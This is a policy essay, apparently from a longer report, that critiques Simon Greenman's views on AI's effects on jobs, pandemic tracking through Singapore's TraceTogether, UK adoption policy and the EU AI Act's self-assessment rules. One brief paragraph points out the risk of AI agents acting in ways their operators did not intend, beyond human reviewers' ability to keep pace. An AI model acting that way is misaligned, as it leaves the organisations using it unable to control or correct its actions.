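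Greenman also says that "we find" job satisfaction rises quite significantly once people start using AI, because it removes drudgery. He cites no survey, and companies that hire an AI consultant may not be typical. Experiments partly support his claim. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas with or without AI, alone or in pairs, and those with AI reported more positive emotions. In four online experiments with 3,562 people, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that participants did better work with AI but felt less motivated and more bored when they moved on to a task without it. These were short exercises, so they cannot show whether people like their jobs more after a year.

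Greenman is much less optimistic about entry-level work. He speaks of a "crisis for recent university graduates", because computers now do the coding and junior legal work from which people used to learn. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) gave some support for this. It used American payroll data and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no such harm in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. The two results are compatible if employers mostly adjust by hiring fewer beginners, which barely changes an average across all ages. Still, the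 evidence available in 2025 gave only limited support for calling this a crisis.

His concern about training does not depend on the exact figure. A company saves money by not hiring juniors and can hope to recruit experienced people from its competitors later, but this fails if every company does it. Greenman asks how employers can preserve career paths and admits that society has not thought the problem through. He advises individuals to be adaptable, give AI clear instructions and challenge its output as they would a junior colleague's. But people usually learn to check a junior's work by first doing such work themselves. He also fears that reliance on AI will weaken critical thinking, the skill he most wants graduates to have.

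### The other risks on Greenman's list

Greenman thinks large-scale job losses are probable, as in earlier technological shifts. Besides bias and false answers, he lists a loss of empathy, the question of who profits, autonomous weapons, the climate impact of computing, and deepfakes, which could damage democracy if voters can no longer tell what is real. He does not rank the risks or give probabilities in the interview, so a board could not use the list to decide what to tackle first.

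The list omits the possibility that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend. This risk matters more now that companies let AI agents carry out long tasks themselves, rather than just draft text for a person to approve. Greenman's idea of AI as a copilot assumes a human reviewer who can keep pace, but Franzen reports that Anthropic said in its prospectus that reviewers may be unable to. Anthropic also said it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it.

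### "Brilliant" but "dumb"

Greenman told the Brunswick Review that AI is brilliant at synthesising knowledge but still "dumb", because it lacks common sense and only mimics reasoning. He cited the linguist Emily Bender, who called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. He also cited a recent report from Apple, probably *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Shojaee and colleagues. It tested models on increasingly hard puzzles, such as moving a stack of discs between pegs, and found that their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics soon pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so failing them was not evidence of poor reasoning. People also make mistakes on long puzzles, so the models' failure on them shows that their reasoning is limited, not that they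 cannot reason.

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, in some cases with proofs that a computer checked step by step. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI only repeats what it has seen, because nobody had written those proofs before. If imitation can produce valid new arguments, saying that AI "mimics" no longer explains anything.

Greenman's point about common sense is better supported, because models still get some questions wrong that most people find easy. But whether an AI has common sense is a poor guide to what it can do. The notes to an earlier podcast, End of the Chain's *Imagination is the Limit of AI*, record the view that driverless cars would need something close to human common sense to work safely. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, whether or not they have such common sense.

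"Uneven" would be a better word than "dumb". A checker can reject every wrong step in a mathematical proof, but few business tasks can be checked that way. Greenman mentions lawyers who filed briefs written with ChatGPT without realising that it is "not necessarily a truth engine". Even if a model had succeeded at difficult mathematics, they would still have needed to look up the cases it cited to find out whether they were real.

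## What Greenman asks of governments in the UK and EU

Greenman has said far less about what governments should do than about what companies should. His main statements on government are a 2020 article on pandemic surveillance, a 2023 article on British AI policy, and a few sentences about the EU AI Act in his 2025 interview. He asks governments to control AI in the 2020 article and the interview, but in the 2023 article he asks Britain to use it.

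### Six conditions for pandemic tracking

In April 2020 governments were using AI and personal data to trace infections and enforce quarantine. Writing for the World Economic Forum, Greenman described facial recognition cameras in Russia, automated text messages in Israel, and South Korea's combination of card payments, phone locations and medical records. He thought such methods saved lives. But he expected a vaccine to take at least 18 months, and argued that governments would need the public's trust to keep tracking people for that long.

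Another problem with voluntary schemes was low uptake, which he illustrated with Singapore's TraceTogether, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which other users a person had been near. About 1 million people had downloaded it, but it needed at least 75% of the country's 5.5 million people, or about 4.1 million. The app recorded an encounter only if both people used it, so if users were spread evenly through the population, 1 million downloads would cover about 3% of encounters, compared with 56% at 75% uptake.

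Greenman set six conditions for governments that use AI and personal data in this way. He did not apply them to TraceTogether, but its later history is a good test of them. *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers most of that history, and TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021) reports that the minister responsible admitted error.

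| Condition | What Greenman asked for | What happened in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | Use the data only during the crisis, then delete it | A bill of February 2021 gave no clear end date |
| Use limits | Restrict the data to specific purposes, such as contact tracing or enforcing quarantine | Police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and had used it in a murder case |
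| Fairness | Treat all citizens equally and include everyone's data | Migrant workers had to take part from May 2020, when citizens could still choose |
| Transparency | Tell people what data the government uses and why | Ministers gave assurances about police use that proved wrong |
| Accountability | Make named, visible officials answerable | The minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, took "full responsibility" |
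| Oversight | Have parliament and independent bodies supervise | The police powers came to light in Parliament, nine months after the launch |

The breach of the use limit did the most damage. In June 2020, Balakrishnan had said the government did not intend to use TraceTogether to catch people breaking existing rules. 68% of Singaporeans surveyed that November were highly confident that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, another minister told Parliament that the police could demand the data under the Criminal Procedure Code. Balakrishnan said he had not been thinking of the code when he gave his assurance. A use limit therefore needs to be a law that overrides other laws, but Greenman's article does not specify this.

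His fairness condition also leaves out migrant workers, because it refers to "all citizens" and they were not citizens. CSIS reports that 47% of them had tested positive by mid-December 2020, and that people who had tested positive could not ask the government to delete their data. The condition should cover everyone whose data a state collects.

The case gives only mixed support to Greenman's view that tracking depends on trust. Nearly 80% of residents were using the app or a wearable version when the news broke, and uptake passed 92% by May 2021. By then the government required people to use the system to enter workplaces, schools and shops, so it could get high participation without relying on trust. Greenman's six conditions do not include consent or specify when a government may make tracking compulsory.

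Most of the conditions are data protection rules that would apply equally to a system without AI. TraceTogether itself mostly matched Bluetooth records. The part most specific to AI is Greenman's demand that governments use algorithms to make decisions only if they can clearly explain the reasons. His firm later supported explainability statements, which are based on the same idea.

### Britain's pro-innovation approach and the Bletchley summit

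The British government chose to regulate AI without a general AI law. Under its pro-innovation approach, set out in a 2022 policy paper and a 2023 white paper, existing regulators apply five shared principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. For example, Ofcom, the communications regulator, would deal with AI-generated content online (Institute for Government, 2023). If an employer used AI to screen applicants, the data protection regulator would deal with their personal data, and existing equality law would cover discrimination.

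This approach uses regulators' knowledge of their industries and lets them issue guidance without waiting for Parliament. It works less well for foundation models, because a bank, a hospital and a recruiter may all use the same model under different regulators, none of which is responsible for the model itself.

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, did not want to rush into regulation, but wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. He hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. O'Sullivan (2023) explained beforehand in *AI Safety Summit* that it would focus on the most powerful AI systems and the risks that people might struggle to foresee. Gill reported in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the US vice president and the president of the European Commission attended, and thought Sunak could claim some successes. The EU and 28 countries, including the United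 States and China, supported the summit's declaration, but it did not bind them to any specific action.

### Action on adoption

In 2023 Greenman also published an article whose title says that Britain's hopes of becoming an AI superpower depend on "action on AI adoption, not just words on AI safety". Best Practice AI lists it as an analysis of UK AI policy and adoption but doesn't summarise his argument. Judging by the title, he thought that Britain would not reach that goal unless its organisations adopted AI widely, and that the government was talking about safety more than it was acting on adoption. The phrase "not just" does not rule out safety work.

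Wilson shared this view. In *Artificial Intelligence x Real Economy*, written for the telecoms company BT in the week of the summit, Wilson said that using AI across British industry and public services was arguably the bigger opportunity. Wilson also complained that debate about AI neglected the businesses that deploy it.

Adoption was low. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) reports that about 10% of firms in a 2023 survey of management practices used AI. According to HCR Law's *Ai in Practice report 2026* (2026), business use has roughly doubled in two years, but 80% of UK businesses still see AI as irrelevant to their work. Sunak now promotes adoption too, and in an article for the small business network Enterprise Nation he cited its finding that only 21% of small firms use AI regularly. These sources measure different things, so they show the general scale of adoption better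 than its exact growth.

Companies that use AI don't necessarily use it well. David Spence of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told a UK Parliament committee in 2026 that adoption was accelerating but very uneven, with a large gap between experiments and AI built into a company's daily work. Another witness said 4% of businesses had bespoke AI tools.

The figures support Greenman's emphasis on adoption, and the 80% suggests that safety policy alone would not solve the problem. A firm that sees no use for AI will not buy it just because a government has tested it. The Bennett School also found that better-managed firms were more likely to use AI. Good management may help firms adopt AI, or having more money and skilled staff may lead to both good management and adoption. If management is the cause, business training could do more for adoption than a campaign about AI.

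Government policy has since moved in the direction of Greenman's title. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, told ministers to "push hard on cross-economy AI adoption". In its formal response, the government said the plan would make the country "an AI superpower". A year later, the government reported it had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions.

More money followed in June 2026, when the technology secretary announced an adoption package of over £200 million. According to Kendall, in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, it includes:

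- an expansion to £100 million of Bridge AI, a scheme that matches British companies with British AI suppliers and helps with skills and AI assurance, meaning checks that a system works as it should;
- £5 million for each AI Growth Zone, to help local businesses adopt AI and train local workers;
- a national prize for adoption that benefits workers;
- more funding to place master's students with British companies.

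Nothing links these policies to Greenman. The title of his article already treats "superpower" as an existing British ambition, so the later use of the word is not evidence of his influence. His firm, Best Practice AI, does publicise one visit to Downing Street in *We sent our Founder, Simon Greenman, to Number 10 to Talk AI*. He attended a roundtable on AI and digital trade with George Hollingbery, who was trade policy minister until 2019. The post does not report what Greenman said.

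It is too early to say whether the policies work. Li objects in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that the government's progress report mostly counts inputs and offers weak evidence of growth. The IMF (2026) thinks Britain is well placed to gain from AI because so much of its economy consists of skilled services, but it finds bottlenecks in infrastructure, finance, regulation, skills and trade. An adoption scheme can help with skills but cannot provide cheap electricity or open foreign markets.

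### Why safety work is more than words

Greenman's title understates what the government did about safety in 2023. Alongside the summit, Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a public body that tests advanced models. Setting it up was action, and it helps businesses as well as the public. A small company that rents a foundation model cannot examine how the developer trained it or run thousands of tests for dangerous behaviour. The institute can do some of this work for everyone.

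Safety also needs public attention because the company that adopts an AI system does not suffer all the harm when the system fails. If a bank's AI helps criminals impersonate people, the victims may be customers of other banks. The bank will therefore spend less on prevention than society would want, and faster adoption would increase the harm.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* argues similarly that the summit moved the world forward on AI safety, despite the mockery it attracted. The action plan itself lists leadership on safety among the "crucial prerequisites" for its ambitions to be credible. Bridge AI now pays for assurance as part of adoption. British policy has come to treat the two as complementary, which fits Greenman's "not just" but makes the contrast in his title look too sharp.

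### What Greenman gets right and wrong about the EU AI Act

Greenman told the Brunswick Review in 2025 that the EU AI Act was "quite a sensible approach". He summarised it as a rule that AI for high-risk uses, such as employment, the justice system and immigration, "must be audited to make sure it's safe and fair". He did not think it unreasonable for a society to ask this.

He is right about the Act's basic design, which matches the rules to the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for loans, carry extra legal duties. For a third group, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated material. The Commission says most AI falls outside these groups and poses little or no risk.

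His description of the audits is wrong in an important way. An audit usually means an independent check, but under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves, without an approved outside assessor (a "notified body"). This applies to seven of the eight categories in the Act's list of high-risk uses, including all three that Greenman mentions. The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where providers must bring in an outside assessor if they have not fully applied the official standards. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require outside checks.

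Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of a self-assessment:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the system's technical documentation to judge whether the system complies with the rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.
3. It verifies that its design process, and its plans for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

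The provider then declares that the system complies. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines, so these are real duties. But a company that sells interview-scoring software will judge its own product before launch, so an employer who hears that the software "complies with the AI Act" should still ask whether anyone else has tested it. Greenman asked for independent oversight in his 2020 article, and the Act provides less of it than his praise suggests.

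### When the rules apply, and to whom

In the interview Greenman said the Act had become law earlier that year. In fact it became law in 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. The duties he praised are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just before they were due to start, entering into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

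| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment and credit scoring |
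| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The Act also applies to British companies. It covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and some systems run from abroad whose results people use in the EU. If a London company sells software that ranks job applicants to an employer in Dublin after December 2027, it must complete the self-assessment and appoint a representative in the EU. If it sells only to employers in Manchester, it must follow British data protection and equality law but not the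 Act. Many companies will probably build one product to the EU's rules, because keeping two versions costs money too. Bid-writing software such as AutogenAI's would not normally be subject to the high-risk duties.

### The cost objection

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the European Commission estimates compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. The upper figure is less than 0.1% of revenue for a supplier with annual sales of €50 million, but about 8% for a start-up with sales of €500,000. The cost therefore favours established suppliers, and Greenman already expects most AI start-ups to fail.

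The delay does not solve this. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real", because they mainly buy time. The missing standards strengthen the objection, because a start-up that prepares early must guess what they will require and may have to pay for the work twice, while one that waits may have to rush.

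Self-assessment saves providers the cost of an outside assessor. The independent audits Greenman described would protect applicants better, but they would cost more and could take longer if there were too few qualified assessors. His version of the Act would therefore be harder to reconcile with fast adoption than the actual Act is.

### Whether strict rules and faster adoption fit together

People usually reconcile them by arguing that rules create trust and trust leads people to use AI. The Commission says its AI policies, including the Act, will strengthen uptake. The CBI, a British employers' group, also says in *UK must accelerate trusted AI adoption to drive growth* that trust and governance help companies use AI more widely. The argument is plausible for hospitals and banks, where a serious failure could end a project. It is less convincing for the four in five British businesses that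 see AI as irrelevant, because they have a reason other than distrust for not using it.

Greenman's two positions are easier to reconcile because they mostly concern different uses of AI. A government can help a builder use AI to write quotes, or a shop to forecast its sales, without involving any high-risk system. It can also require strict checks before software rejects a job applicant or an asylum claim. The two aims conflict only where the government wants to spread a high-risk use, as with AI in schools or recruitment. In those cases, someone has to decide how much delay and expense the extra protection is worth.

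In the interview Greenman does not say how he would make that choice, or whether Britain should copy the Act. He favours both adoption and audits, but does not say there which British uses of AI he would audit, who should audit them or who should pay. He has a commercial interest in laws like the Act, since his firm sells a governance playbook matched to it.
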